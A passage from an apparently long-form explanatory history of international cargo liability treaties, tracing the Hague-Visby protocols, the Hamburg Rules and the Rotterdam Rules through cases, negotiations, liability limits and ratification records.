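The protocols' narrowness may have kept some states from joining, because a state that objected to the defences themselves gained little by doing so. In March 1968, a month after the Brussels signing, UNCTAD called for a working group whose work would include revising the 1924 treaty, according to AALCO, an intergovernmental body of Asian and African states that advises on international law. Governments unhappy with the Rules now had a reason to wait. According to the same document, experts from the Latin American Free Trade Association recommended the 1968 protocol to their members that May. Ecuador was the only Latin American country to join it, though Mexico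 joined the 1979 protocol in 1994. Fifteen of the 24 states that joined the 1968 protocol are European.

Treaty membership still understates how far the amended rules spread. Canada enacted them without ratifying either protocol, and India enacted them in 2025. Clarke found in 2001 that most major trading nations other than the United States followed the Hague-Visby Rules or an adaptation of them. The narrow change therefore spread widely, but slowly, and often through national statutes that each country could alter as it liked.

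### The price of several versions in force

By then a claimant might face the 1924 text, the 1968 text with limits in gold, the 1979 text with limits in SDRs, or a national variation on any of them. *The Hague Visby Rules* describes how France applies the original Rules to imports from countries that kept them and the amended Rules to its exports. Belgium applies the amended Rules to both imports and exports, and the United States applies its 1936 Act to both. A crate shipped from Antwerp to New York is therefore subject to one limit in a Belgian court and another in an American court, which gives each side a reason to fight over where the case is heard.

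The limits never converged either. *Survey of Package Limitation by Jurisdiction* (1999), published by the protection and indemnity club Steamship Mutual, lists £100 for the Bahamas, 2,000 dinars for Algeria, 400 gold pesos for Argentina and 666.67 SDR for Australia. At that year's exchange rates, Australia's limit was worth more than five times £100 in banknotes. Ten years later, Gard's *Hague, Hague-Visby and Hamburg Rules* (2009) still gave Ghana's limit as £100 or 200 Ghanaian pounds, a currency Ghana had abandoned in 1965.

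The original 1924 Rules can be the most generous version to cargo owners. In the *Rosa S*, an English case summarised in the CML CMI Database, the judge held that the £100 in those Rules meant £100 in gold value, and the carrier owed 6,491.25 Kenyan pounds. Once courts read the text that way, cargo owners had good reason to argue that the 1924 Rules applied rather than the version meant to improve on them.

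That happened in the *Superior Pescadores* case. In January 2008 the ship loaded machinery at Antwerp for a gas plant in Yemen. The cargo shifted in the Bay of Biscay, causing losses of more than $3.6 million. The shipowner accepted liability up to the Hague-Visby limit and paid just over $400,000, but the cargo owners wanted about $200,000 more. Their bills of lading contained a widely used "paramount clause", which states the liability rules that govern the contract. This one incorporated the Hague Rules of 1924 "as enacted in the country of shipment". Belgium had enacted the Hague-Visby Rules, so the dispute was over whether the clause meant the original Rules or the amended version.

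The answer mattered because, at the price of gold at the time, the 1924 limit was higher for packages weighing up to about ten tonnes and the Hague-Visby limit was higher for heavier ones, as Males (2014) explained in the trial judgment in *Yemgas v Superior Pescadores*. The cargo owners claimed the higher limit for each package, which under one bill of lading meant the 1924 limit for four packages and the Hague-Visby limit for two. They relied on an article that lets the parties agree on a higher limit than the treaty's.

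Males would have preferred to read the clause as meaning the amended Rules, but felt obliged to follow earlier decisions that pointed to the 1924 text. The cargo owners still lost, because he did not believe sensible businesspeople had meant to agree to such a "pick and mix" of limits through a clause they knew would be largely ineffective.

The Court of Appeal dismissed their appeal on 24 February 2016, but for a different reason. Steamship Mutual's *Cogenbill 'Paramount Clause'* reports that the court held that a clause like this one adopts the Hague-Visby Rules when the country of shipment has enacted them. Lord Justice Tomlinson, one of the judges, had to correct himself. As a barrister in 1996, he had argued unsuccessfully that a reference to a Canadian statute "as amended" did not cover the new act that had replaced it. As a trial judge in 2001, he had decided that Italy's Hague-Visby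 law was not an enactment of the Hague Rules, one of the decisions Males felt obliged to follow.

The dispute, over about $200,000, had taken eight years and two courts to settle. The protocols were partly the cause, but the trade had also kept printing a clause that did not mention the amended Rules decades after they took effect, though some other standard clauses did. In a similar Australian case from 2022 that the CMI describes, the parties disputed which of four liability regimes applied to a shipment. The trial judge identified six before deciding that the carrier could limit its liability to £100.

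Nobody seems to have measured what such disputes cost the trade as a whole. The CMI, which is campaigning for a replacement treaty, writes of "considerable wastage of funds" every year but gives no figure. When UNCTAD surveyed governments, carriers and shippers for its 1971 report, none raised a specific grievance about conflicts between conventions and national laws, but the 1968 protocol was not yet in force. Thirty years later Clarke found growing concern among governments and industry about the diversity of rules. A senior figure at the shipping line Maersk complained in 2000 of "uncertainty and unnecessary litigation", although carriers had generally maintained that the existing rules were uniform enough.

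The 2016 ruling also does not settle what the same clause would mean for goods shipped from China or Australia. The CMI raises this harder question because both countries' laws mix parts of the Hague, Hague-Visby and Hamburg texts.

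## What the Hamburg Rules changed and which states joined

In March 1978 seventy-eight states met in Hamburg and changed the rule on when a carrier is liable, which the 1968 protocol had left unchanged. Their treaty, the Hamburg Rules, abolished the nautical fault defence and required the carrier to prove that it had taken care of the goods. No state voted against it. Thirty-six states have joined, one and a half times as many as ever joined the 1968 protocol, but hardly any are large trading nations.

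### The complaint against the Hague Rules

According to *The UNCITRAL Draft Convention on Carriage of Goods by Sea (Part I)* (Sweeney, 1975), developing countries believed that traditional maritime law worsened their balance of payments and helped keep them poor. The Hague Rules left much of the risk with cargo owners, who had to insure against it, and critics saw no sign that carriers charged lower freight rates in return.

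The UNCITRAL secretariat also made a legal argument, in a note to the United Nations (1994) edition of the treaty. The nautical fault defence dated from a time when owners could not control their ships on long voyages and merchants and shipowners thought of a voyage as a joint venture. The secretariat argued that faster ships and better communications had made those reasons for the defence obsolete, and that the loss should fall on whoever could take steps to prevent it.

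Chile raised the subject at UNCITRAL's first session in 1968. UNCTAD soon began its own study of bills of lading, but developed states did not want UNCTAD writing maritime law. The drafting passed to UNCITRAL in 1971. UNCITRAL tripled its working group to twenty-one states, and the group produced a draft by February 1975.

Historians often describe the treaty as a project of the developing world. A UNCITRAL secretariat essay in the Comité Maritime International's *Rotterdam Rules Booklet* (2023) links it to developing countries' desire for "substantial reform". But Sweeney (1991), in *UNCITRAL and The Hamburg Rules*, denies that there was ever a confrontation between North and South, since most nations own both ships and cargo. Sweeney headed the American delegation at Hamburg and supports the treaty, so he had reason to present it as a shared project. Still, he persuasively lists Australia,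 Canada, France, Norway and the United States as developed states whose help was essential. The United States, followed by Australia and Canada, had legislated against British carriers' exclusion clauses before 1914.

The working group also considered writing another protocol to the Hague Rules instead of a new convention. The Warsaw Convention on air transport was a discouraging example. It had so many protocols by then that its latest revision needed a very complex formula to accommodate states bound by different versions. The delegates chose a new convention, "not without misgivings", which meant that a state would have to accept or refuse all of it.

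### A trade between defences and limits

The Hamburg conference mostly kept the draft, rejecting about 85% of the 263 proposed amendments. The hardest questions were the basis of liability, the limit on liability, and the conduct that would make a carrier lose that limit. Delegates negotiated the three together, as the United States had suggested. A committee of fourteen states made little progress, so its chairman, Mohsen Chafik of Egypt, turned to a group of five: Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union and the United States.

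The Dutch and Soviet delegates wanted to keep the nautical fault defence. Norway proposed that carriers give it up in exchange for liability limits that claimants could almost never break. The Americans opened at 3 SDR per kilogram, and the Dutch and Soviets at 1.5 SDR with the fire defence unchanged. The five settled on 2.5 SDR and a special rule for fire. When the larger committee could not agree on a limit for late delivery, Chafik reused the number and proposed two and a half times the freight, which Sweeney attributes to exhaustion rather than logic.

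The American negotiators at least had a Commerce Department study of customs records, which suggested that 2.5 SDR per kilogram would fully cover 98.5% of the country's seaborne exports by weight, but only 70.4% by value. Bulk goods such as grain are rarely worth more than the limit, while machinery often is.

The conference adopted the treaty at midnight on 30 March 1978, by sixty-eight votes to none with three abstentions. Voting for a text commits a government to very little, and the first doubts appeared within a year. The US State Department's Legal Adviser opposed signing on policy grounds. Warren Christopher, the Deputy Secretary of State, overruled him, and the United States signed on 30 April 1979, the last day it could.

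### Presumed fault

Under article 5(1), the carrier is liable for loss, damage or delay if the cause arose while it was in charge of the goods, unless it proves that it and its staff "took all measures that could reasonably be required" to avoid the event and its consequences. The article does not mention fault, so a court might have read it as imposing something close to liability without fault. To prevent this, the delegates attached a "common understanding" to the treaty stating that liability rests on presumed fault, which means the carrier normally has the burden of proof.

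Suppose again that ten crates come off the ship soaked in seawater. If the ship ran aground because an officer carelessly misjudged a turn, the carrier now has to pay. The carrier can still escape liability if it proves that a storm broke a hatch the crew had properly maintained and secured. The Hamburg Rules dropped the seventeen defences of the Hague Rules, but most of the events those defences listed would still excuse a carrier that could show it had been careful.

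Article 5(7) covers losses with more than one cause. If bad stowage and a storm together ruin a shipment, the carrier owes only the part of the loss that the stowage caused, but it has to prove how much the storm contributed. If it cannot, it owes the full loss, up to the liability limit.

The main exception is fire, where the claimant has to prove fault. The Hamburg rule is still better for cargo owners than the Hague one, because the carrier is also liable for its crew's carelessness, such as when a deckhand's cigarette sets fire to a cargo of cotton. But the cotton's owner must prove that the cigarette caused the fire, on a ship the owner may never have seen. Either side can require a survey into the cause of the fire, which helps a little.

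### Delay, limits and the choice of court

The Hague Rules contain no provision on late delivery. Under the Hamburg Rules, goods are late if they miss an agreed date or, if there is none, take longer than a diligent carrier would reasonably need. After a further 60 days, the owner can treat them as lost. The carrier's liability for delay is limited to two and a half times the freight on the delayed goods, up to the total freight under the contract. If the freight is $100 for each of forty crates and ten arrive late, a buyer that has to shut a production line can recover up to $2,500. If all forty are late, the cap is $4,000. According to Sweeney, the American delegation stated for the record, without objection, that this low limit covers only economic losses, so fruit that rots because of a delay falls under the ordinary limit.

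The ordinary limit is 835 SDR per package or 2.5 SDR per kilogram, whichever is higher. Both figures are 25% above those in the 1979 protocol. For ten crates of 200 kilograms each, listed separately in the bill of lading, the limit rises from about 6,667 SDR to 8,350 SDR. Carriers lose the protection of the limit only for deliberate or knowingly reckless conduct, the same test as in the 1968 protocol.

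Several less contested changes also favoured cargo owners.

| | Hague-Visby Rules | Hamburg Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Loading to discharge | All the time the carrier has charge of the goods, including in port |
| Documents | Bills of lading and similar documents of title | Any contract of carriage by sea except a charterparty |
| Voyages | Mainly exports from member states | Exports from and imports into member states |
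| Deck cargo and live animals | Mostly excluded | Included, with special rules |
| Notice of hidden damage | 3 days | 15 days |
| Time to sue | 1 year | 2 years |

The first change may be the most valuable. The United Nations note cites an estimate that most loss and damage occurs in port, where carriers often hold goods before loading and after discharge.

The treaty also made it harder for a carrier to make claimants sue in a court of its choosing. Under article 21, the claimant can sue at the port of loading or discharge, at the carrier's principal place of business, or at the place where the parties made the contract if the carrier has an office there. The claimant can also sue in a court named in the bill of lading, but doesn't have to. Article 22 gives the claimant a similar choice of place for arbitration. A Kenyan buyer with a modest claim over goods unloaded in Mombasa can therefore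 sue there, even if the bill requires all disputes to be heard in London.

A carrier that hires another carrier for part of the voyage usually remains liable for the whole voyage, and the claimant can pursue either carrier for the full amount. Simon Ledsham, a Montreal lawyer quoted in *Canada formally rejects Hamburg Rules in maritime law update* (Gruske, 2023), thinks this increases the risk for both carriers.

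### The terms of joining

The United States joined the Hague Rules in 1937 with reservations that suited its own statute. Article 29 of the Hamburg Rules forbids reservations, so a government that objected only to losing the nautical fault defence could not join and keep it.

Article 31 also requires a new member to denounce the Hague Rules and the 1968 protocol, but lets the member put this off for up to five years after the Hamburg Rules take effect. Egypt used this option to postpone its departure until November 1997, according to the UK P&I Club's *Package and Kilo Limitations of 148 Countries & Ratification of Conventions*. The requirement presumably explains why Lebanon, another Hamburg member, left the 1968 protocol.

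The drafters wanted to avoid creating more overlapping versions, but the clause made joining early unattractive. A country could accept the 1968 protocol and stay in the same treaty system as its neighbours, but to join the Hamburg Rules it had to leave a system to which most of its trading partners still belonged. Joining didn't give it uniform rules either, because the Hamburg Rules apply to imports as well. If machinery is shipped from Germany to Kenya, a Kenyan court must apply the Hamburg Rules, whereas a German court can apply Germany's version of Hague-Visby.

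### Thirty-six members and a small share of trade

The treaty needed twenty states to enter into force, with no minimum tonnage. Twelve had joined by February 1988, according to *United Nations Convention on the Carriage of Goods by Sea, 1978 (Hamburg)*, a note by UNCITRAL's secretariat. Zambia became the twentieth on 7 October 1991, and the rules entered into force on 1 November 1992, more than fourteen years after their adoption.

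UNCITRAL now lists thirty-six parties to the Hamburg Rules. Nineteen are African, and twelve, including Zambia, are landlocked but still have cargo to protect. Eight parties signed before ratifying, and the other twenty-eight acceded without signing. Twenty more states, among them Brazil, France, Germany, Singapore and the United States, have signed but never ratified. Recent additions include Peru, which acceded in 2021, and Ecuador, which ratified in July 2025, forty-seven years after signing.

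More states have joined the Hamburg Rules than the 1968 protocol, thirty-six against twenty-four, but nobody in the trade would call the Rules more successful. UNCTAD, which had pressed for reform, admitted in its *Review of Maritime Transport, 2009* (2009) that they had "failed to attract widespread acceptance". Ainuson (2006), in a master's thesis, pointed out that the members included none of the rich Arab oil exporters, and that even Nigeria and Kenya accounted for very little of the world's maritime trade. Liberia, a party since 2005, has one of the world's largest ship registers, but this makes little difference because the Rules apply regardless of a ship's nationality.

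The best figures come from Transport Canada, which had to report regularly on whether Canada should adopt the rules. It calculated that the thirty-four countries then in the Hamburg system accounted for 3.56% of Canada's waterborne trade in 2018, and members of the Hague or Hague-Visby Rules for 46.44%. The remaining half was with countries in neither group, mainly China, whose maritime code combines elements of Hague-Visby and Hamburg. Peru's later accession would add 0.4 percentage points to the Hamburg share.

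These figures cover one country's trade, so they don't measure the share of world trade under the rules, but they show how much depended on a few governments. The preceding edition, Transport Canada's *Report to Parliament*, estimated that if every signatory had ratified, the Hamburg share of Canadian trade in 2013 would have been about 35% instead of about 4%. The United States alone would have accounted for roughly half of that 35%.

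### The argument over insurance costs

Carriers opposed any change to the Hague-Visby system both before and after the conference. They argued that greater liability would raise their premiums for protection and indemnity cover, which shippers would end up paying for through higher freight rates. They also predicted that the parties would have to relitigate half a century of decisions. Each of the old defences had its own case law, and a new text with a reversed burden of proof would make much of it useless.

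Supporters replied that presumed fault was already normal in other kinds of transport. The European conventions on road and rail carriage from the 1950s have no equivalent of the nautical fault defence. Airlines once had a similar defence for pilot error, but governments removed it by protocol in the same decade. Courts would therefore have plenty of decisions to draw on. This answers much, but not all, of the point about case law, because a precedent about a lorry is of limited help in a case about a ship's ballast tanks. The cost of relitigation would also fall as decisions accumulated, but the first states to join would pay most of it.

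In the United States, the defence for navigational errors was already worth less than carriers suggested. When both ships were at fault in a collision, American courts let the cargo owner recover the full loss from the other ship, whose owner could then recover part of that payment from the carrier. The carrier therefore paid indirectly for an error that the defence was supposed to excuse. Carriers tried to reverse this with a clause in their bills of lading, but the Supreme Court held the clause void in 1952.

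The supporters' main argument about premiums was that the cost would mostly move from one insurer to another. Suppose cargo worth $1 million is lost each year through navigational errors. Under the Hague Rules the cargo insurers bear that loss. Under the Hamburg Rules the total loss is the same, but they can recover most of it from the carriers' clubs. Some supporters expected savings, because traders would no longer pay for two sets of insurance against the same risk. But traders would still need cargo insurance for losses above the limit, for accidents without fault and for their share of rescue costs. They might pay for most of their old policy and also, through freight, for the carrier's extra cover. Legal costs could also rise if insurers pursued more claims against each other.

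The timing of premium changes made this worse. Sweeney noted in 1975 that marine underwriters liked to have five years of claims history before setting a rate, so cargo premiums might hardly fall at first, while carriers' premiums would probably rise for a few years. Traders could expect to pay more in the first years, even if the long-run cost was zero.

Neither side could prove its case about how the Hamburg Rules would affect costs. After the conference, people on both sides spent five years looking for reliable data and gave up, by Sweeney's account. The clubs that insured carriers set individual rates that depended on competition, fleet size and past claims, so it was hard to isolate the effect of a liability rule. A 1987 UNCTAD study concluded that the increase in carriers' costs was probably negligible, but it relied on the reasoning of Erling Selvig, a Norwegian law professor, rather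 than on measurements. The confident predictions of higher costs lacked data too. This uncertainty gave governments deciding whether to ratify a reason to keep the rules they already had.

Cargo insurers also opposed the treaty, which is odd because it would have let them recover more money from carriers. Sweeney suspects they feared that customers would ask why they still needed cargo insurance. That is plausible, but it is an opponent's guess. Their stated preference for a familiar system is enough to explain their opposition, particularly as insurers often settled claims against each other in bulk. The clubs might have welcomed the extra business if they had been ordinary companies, but they belong to the shipowners.

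Shippers' councils from Europe, North America, Australia and East Asia did not form an alliance to promote the Hamburg Rules until 1987, nine years after the conference. By then carriers' views had hardened. In 1974 the Comité Maritime International had proposed to drop the defence for careless management of the ship and keep only the one for careless navigation, but in 1990 its national associations voted sixteen to twelve to keep the management defence and twenty to nine to keep the navigation defence.

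### Countries that borrowed parts or waited

The four Nordic countries never ratified the Hamburg Rules. The UK P&I Club reports that they added parts of the Rules to their own codes for domestic voyages and trade among themselves, but kept the Hague-Visby limits, the one-year deadline for suing and the nautical fault defence. Norway kept this defence even though it had proposed the deal that abolished it at Hamburg.

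Australia initially went further, with a 1991 statute that scheduled the Hamburg Rules to take effect three years later unless Parliament decided otherwise. Australia then postponed them and in 1998 amended its Hague-Visby law instead. The amendments added liability for delay and for goods in port but kept the nautical fault defence.

Supporters in the United States proposed a plan, known as the "trigger", under which the country would ratify the 1968 protocol at once and the Hamburg Rules when enough of its trading partners had ratified them. The plan took almost two years to negotiate. The responsible committee of the Maritime Law Association, the professional body of American shipping lawyers, approved it unanimously, but the full association rejected it in May 1983, chiefly because cargo insurers opposed it. Shippers would not accept the 1968 protocol unless it led to the Hamburg Rules,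 carriers and insurers would not accept the Hamburg Rules, and the government would not send the Senate anything that the industry did not fully support.

Canada did enact a compromise of this kind. A study funded by its transport department recommended the Hamburg Rules in 1982, as did the department itself in 1984. Shippers agreed, but carriers, legal experts and both groups of insurers preferred Hague-Visby. In 1993 Canada therefore adopted the Hague-Visby Rules, with a provision for bringing in the Hamburg Rules later. Section 44 of the Government of Canada's *Marine Liability Act* (2003) required the minister to consider the switch every five years and report to Parliament.

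Every report recommended staying with Hague-Visby to remain consistent with Canada's main trading partners. The last one, due by January 2020, concluded that governments no longer considered the Hamburg Rules a viable replacement. According to the customs broker Axxess International (2023), Parliament removed every mention of the Hamburg Rules from the Act through a budget law that took effect on 22 June 2023. Ledsham told Gruske that there was a good chance Canada would eventually modernise its law through the Rotterdam Rules instead.

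## What the Rotterdam Rules tried to settle and whom the compromises lost

In the 1990s the Maritime Law Association of the United States began drafting a bill to rewrite the country's 1936 statute. Australia and China already had hybrid laws, and the American bill would have added another variation. In 1997 the International Group, the umbrella body of the protection and indemnity clubs, asked the CMI to talk the Americans out of it. The CMI's executive council declined because, according to the CMI's own record, it had no power over national legislation and thought the bill might help persuade the industry that it needed a new convention.

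The CMI had been studying the problem since 1988, so the bill did not start the project. But the bill put the clubs in much the same position as British carriers in 1921, who preferred common rules to conflicting national laws. The American lawyers then set their bill aside and joined the international talks, so the threat that had worried the clubs faded before there was a treaty to ratify. In Britain, by contrast, the prospect of compulsory legislation had lasted until Parliament acted.

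### From a study of paperless trade to a full convention

UNCITRAL came to the subject through its work on electronic commerce. In 1996 it noted that treaties and national laws left large gaps in the rules on how bills of lading worked, and it asked the CMI for help. The CMI started with topics that no treaty covered, such as electronic documents, but found that these also raised questions about the liability rules. In January 1999 it reported that most of its national associations expected a third liability convention to make the confusion worse, and that a new text would have to replace all the earlier ones.

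The negotiators dealt with this risk in article 89. A state that joins the Rotterdam Rules must denounce the older treaties, but the denunciation takes effect only when the new rules start to bind that state. A government that ratifies early therefore keeps its old law until then.

The CMI delivered a draft in December 2001, and a UNCITRAL working group rewrote it over thirteen sessions between 2002 and January 2008. UNCITRAL's sixty member states come from every region, and other governments and trade bodies could take part as observers. Faria lists the European Shippers' Council and the freight forwarders' federation FIATA among the observers at the recent sessions, and both later criticised the result. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 11 December 2008.

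Schelin (2009), who led Sweden's delegation for all six years, describes the negotiations in *The UNCITRAL Convention on Carriage of Goods by Sea*. UNCITRAL avoids votes and treats a text as agreed once a significant majority of states, including some of the more important ones, either supports it or can accept it. Delegates make most of the deals in the corridors, and a government that cannot openly back a compromise may accept it privately and stay silent in the debate. This helped the group finish a treaty of ninety-six articles, but it also made silence easy to mistake for agreement. Schelin doubts that the delegates ever reached a real consensus on inland transport or the limits of liability.

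### Who has to prove what

Article 17, reprinted in CMI's *The Rotterdam Rules Convention*, shifts the burden of proof back and forth between the buyer and the carrier. Suppose again that ten crates come off the ship soaked in seawater. The buyer has to prove that the damage, or the event that caused it, occurred while the carrier was responsible for the goods. A bill of lading that records them in good condition and a survey on delivery would normally be enough. If nobody can explain the damage, the carrier pays. Faria describes the underlying assumption as being that damage always has a cause, and that the carrier bears the risk that nobody finds it.

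The carrier can escape liability by proving that a cause of the damage was not its own fault or that of its crew, employees or contractors. It can instead prove that one of fifteen listed events, such as a storm, a war or bad packing, caused or contributed to the damage, without first having to prove that it was careful.

If the carrier proves that there was a storm, the buyer can still win by proving that the carrier's fault contributed to the event the carrier relies on. The buyer can also point to a cause that is not on the list, such as a hatch that the crew closed badly, and the carrier then has to prove that it was not at fault for the hatch. Or the buyer can prove that the damage probably resulted from an unseaworthy ship, an inadequate crew or an unfit container. The carrier must then prove either that the defect did not cause the damage or that it used due diligence.

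Under the Rotterdam Rules, if the storm and the hatch both contributed to the loss, the carrier pays only for the part the hatch caused. Under the Hamburg Rules, it would owe the whole loss unless it could prove the storm's share. The Rotterdam Rules have no rule on who must prove the shares, so a court has to divide the loss without one. This is one of the few points on which cargo interests do worse than under Hamburg.

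The list of events looks like a step back from the Hamburg Rules, which had none. Faria explains that several delegations considered the list unnecessary in their own legal systems but did not object to it, and that the working group kept it partly to preserve the case law on the Hague list. However, the Rotterdam Rules drop the nautical fault defence, as the Hamburg Rules did. Fire remains on the list, but the carrier can no longer rely on it if the claimant proves that a careless deckhand started the fire.

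Under the Hague Rules, the carrier's duty to make the ship seaworthy ends when the voyage begins. Article 14 of the Rotterdam Rules also extends that duty to the whole voyage and to any containers the carrier supplies. If the hull starts to leak at sea because of a defect that no inspection in port would have revealed, the carrier still has a defence for the leak itself, but it must now take reasonable care to have the ship repaired.

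The Hamburg Rules were also more generous to shippers on delay. Under article 21 of the Rotterdam Rules, goods are late only if they arrive after the time the parties agreed. The Hamburg Rules also cover shippers who agreed no time, by counting goods as late if they take longer than a diligent carrier would need.

### One crate under five sets of rules

An example shows how much difference these changes make. A 400-kilogram crate holds a machine worth 20,000 SDR, or a little under $27,000 at the rates for 3 December 2026 in the IMF's *Currency units per SDR for December 2026* (2026). The machine is a total loss, and the shipper did not declare its value.

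Article 59 of the Rotterdam Rules limits the carrier's liability to 875 SDR per package or 3 SDR per kilogram, whichever is higher. For this crate the weight formula gives the higher figure, 1,200 SDR. Weight also decides the limit under Hamburg (2.5 SDR per kilogram) and Hague-Visby (2 SDR). The original Hague Rules and the American statute have no weight formula, so their limits are £100 and $500 however heavy the crate is.

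| Rules | Limit for the crate | Share of its value | Recovery if a navigation error caused the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Hague, £100 in banknotes | About 97 SDR | 0.5% | Normally nothing |
| American 1936 Act, $500 | About 374 SDR | 1.9% | Normally nothing |
| Hague-Visby | 800 SDR | 4% | Normally nothing |
| Hamburg | 1,000 SDR | 5% | 1,000 SDR |
| Rotterdam | 1,200 SDR | 6% | 1,200 SDR |

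The last column includes "normally" because the buyer may be able to show that the ship was already unseaworthy when it sailed, as in the *CMA CGM Libra*. Otherwise, the buyer recovers nothing under Hague-Visby and 1,200 SDR under Rotterdam. Ending the nautical fault defence accounts for 800 SDR of that difference and the higher limit for only 400, so the basis of liability matters more here than the limit. If the crew had crushed the crate through bad stowage, the carrier would be liable under all five sets of rules, and the buyer would gain only the 400 SDR from Rotterdam's higher limit.

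If the court reads the £100 in the first row as gold, as the English judge did in the *Rosa S*, the limit becomes the price of about 732 grams of gold. That would cover the whole machine if gold costs more than roughly $37 a gram, and it has cost well over that throughout the 2020s. On this reading, the buyer recovers the most under the oldest text, provided that the carrier has no defence.

The American limit can be just as harsh on real cargo. In a 1999 Australian case that the CMI cites, a stevedore unloading containers knocked a cruiser worth $88,000 off the ship and onto the wharf, and it was a total loss. The American statute applied because the boat had come from the United States, so the carrier and the stevedore could both limit their liability to $500.

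Even under the Rotterdam limit, the buyer or its cargo insurer bears 94% of the loss on the machine. An exporter of expensive machinery would still need nearly as much cargo insurance as before.

### Cover from door to door

Exporters now often hire one carrier for the whole journey from factory to customer. The Rotterdam Rules therefore cover the goods from when the carrier receives them until it delivers them, including on land, as long as part of the journey is by sea. Both critics and supporters called this a "maritime plus" regime.

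Suppose the crate travels from Munich to Antwerp by lorry, to New York by ship and to Chicago by train. If the damage clearly happened on the lorry, then under article 26 the European road convention determines the carrier's liability, the limit and the time to sue. No such treaty covers the American railway, so if the damage happened there, the Rotterdam Rules govern the buyer's claim against the carrier. The buyer could also sue the railway company directly under American railway law. If nobody can tell where the damage happened, as is common with a sealed container, the Rotterdam limit applies.

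According to Schelin, two opposing camps heavily criticized this compromise. Some states wanted one set of rules for the whole journey and saw the exception for road and rail treaties as an anomaly. Others wanted the treaty to stop at the port. Many European countries had copied the road and rail conventions into their domestic law, with weight-based liability limits well above the maritime ones. Article 26 gives precedence to international treaties but not to national statutes, so the lower maritime limit could override the higher limits in those domestic laws.

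Faria replied that outside Europe and a few long land corridors, most journeys that combine several kinds of transport are mainly a long ocean crossing. UNCTAD had also warned since 2001 that countries and regions would write their own conflicting rules without a global treaty. The geographic argument is good for trade across the Pacific but weaker for trade within Europe, which Faria names as the main exception and where the organised opposition was strongest.

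At the end of the negotiations, several important states asked for the right to apply the treaty only from port to port. They did not get it, because article 90 forbids reservations.

### Contracts that depart from the rules

Since 1924 the central feature of the Hague system had been that a carrier could not reduce its liability by contract. Article 80 of the Rotterdam Rules relaxes this rule for "volume contracts", in which a carrier agrees to transport a specified quantity of goods in a series of shipments over an agreed period. The parties may give each other more or fewer rights than the treaty does. For instance, they could halve the limit of liability, and the wording seems broad enough for them to bring back the nautical fault defence.

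The negotiators added several safeguards. The contract must state prominently that it departs from the treaty, and the parties must either negotiate it individually or mark the clauses that depart. The carrier must also have offered the shipper a contract on the treaty's ordinary terms. No contract can remove the duty to keep the ship seaworthy and properly crewed, or protect a party that causes damage deliberately or recklessly. A buyer who was not party to the contract is bound only if they expressly consent, and a clause in the bill of lading does not count as consent.

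Critics objected that small shippers with only one carrier to choose from would have to accept whatever terms it offered. The treaty sets no minimum quantity for a volume contract, and Lee, a specialist in trade disputes, noted that a contract for three containers a year could qualify. Companies such as Walmart and Cargill can bargain with a shipping line, but a small exporter usually cannot. The carrier's duty to offer ordinary terms partly answers the objection, but article 80 does not control the price it charges for them.

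Schelin thought that small shippers were fairly safe and that freight forwarders were at greater risk. A forwarder collects small consignments and ships them together, so it is a carrier to its customers and a shipper to the shipping line. Suppose it owes a customer 1,200 SDR for the ruined machine but can recover only 400 SDR under its volume contract with the line. It loses 800 SDR, even though it never handled the crate. Schelin feared that forwarders would stop accepting liability as carriers and go back to acting only as agents, which would hurt small shippers in the end.

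Schelin also expected almost all container cargo to move on individually negotiated terms. If that is right, the exception could cover more trade than the rule, and critics had good reason to spend so much effort on it. Several states that had opposed article 80 accepted it once the safeguards were added, but one important trading state, which Schelin does not name, still could not accept it.

### Higher limits and no procedure for raising them

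Some states wanted to keep the Hague-Visby limits. They argued that these already covered almost 90% of cargo claims at sea, and that a limit set much higher would hardly limit anything. Others wanted to go well beyond the Hamburg figures. They replied that the 90% figure did not hold for exporters of heavy machinery, and that members of the Hamburg Rules could not easily defend a limit below Hamburg's at home.

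According to Schelin, the states that wanted low liability limits agreed at the working group's last session to 875 SDR per package and 3 SDR per kilogram, about 5% and 20% above the Hamburg limits. In return, the group deleted two draft provisions. One would have applied the highest available limit when nobody could tell on which part of the journey the damage had happened. The other set out how to revise the limits in future.

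The first camp had to accept liability limits 31% to 50% above those in Hague-Visby, and the second had to accept that inflation would erode the new limits. At the 2008 UNCITRAL session that approved the treaty, several states, including some of the more important trading nations, said they were not satisfied.

Without the deleted clause, changing a limit takes a full revision conference, which at least a third of the member states have to request, rather than the quicker procedure Clarke had recommended. The 2008 limits have never applied to a shipment as treaty law, and even at 2% inflation a year they would have lost about 30% of their purchasing power by 2026.

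### Electronic records and optional chapters

The chapters on electronic documents, the project's original subject, caused much less trouble. The law had tied the right to claim the goods to a paper bill of lading, but ships often arrived before the paper did. Faria recounts that private schemes for electronic bills repeatedly conflicted with statutes and treaties that assumed a paper original.

Under article 8, an electronic record has the same effect as a paper document if the carrier and the shipper agree to use one. "Exclusive control" of the record takes the place of possession. The parties need a procedure for issuing and transferring the record, keeping it intact and showing who holds it. Other chapters also contain new rules on who may redirect goods in transit and what a carrier can do with cargo that nobody collects.

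But states no longer need the Rotterdam Rules to modernise their documents. In 2017 UNCITRAL produced a model law on electronic transferable records, which a parliament can adopt without joining any treaty. Twenty-six states signed a narrower convention on negotiable cargo documents, which China initiated, on the day it opened for signature in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *La Chine et 25 autres pays signent la Convention des Nations Unies* (2026).

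The chapters on courts and arbitration follow the Hamburg Rules in giving the claimant a choice of places to sue, and add the places where the carrier received and delivered the goods. A clause that sends every dispute to a single court binds the parties only if it is in a volume contract. But these chapters apply only in states that declare they accept them. In any other member state, a bill of lading may still require a buyer to sue in London.

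Making the chapters on jurisdiction and arbitration optional kept disagreement over them from blocking the treaty. Schelin notes that it also let each EU member state decide whether to ratify. Lee objected that the option would leave claimants unsure where they could sue. That is true, but claimants already face the same uncertainty under the Hague-Visby Rules, which have no chapter on jurisdiction.

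### Shipowners in favour, European shippers against

The main shipowners' associations and the protection and indemnity clubs supported the treaty. Lee names the International Chamber of Shipping, the European shipowners' association and BIMCO, another large shipping association. FreightWaves' *15 countries sign Rotterdam Rules*, a report on the September 2009 signing ceremony, adds the World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, and the National Industrial Transportation League, the main American shippers' league. The American Institute of Marine Underwriters, a trade body for marine insurers, also endorsed the text. This coalition was much broader than the one behind the Hamburg Rules, which carriers and cargo insurers had both fought.

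Carriers supported the treaty even though it took away their oldest defence. Lee argues that they did so because the rules as a whole still favour them. The list of events, the division of losses with several causes and the freedom to negotiate volume contracts all support that view. Carriers also wanted uniform rules, and the defence was worth less to them than it had been in 1924.

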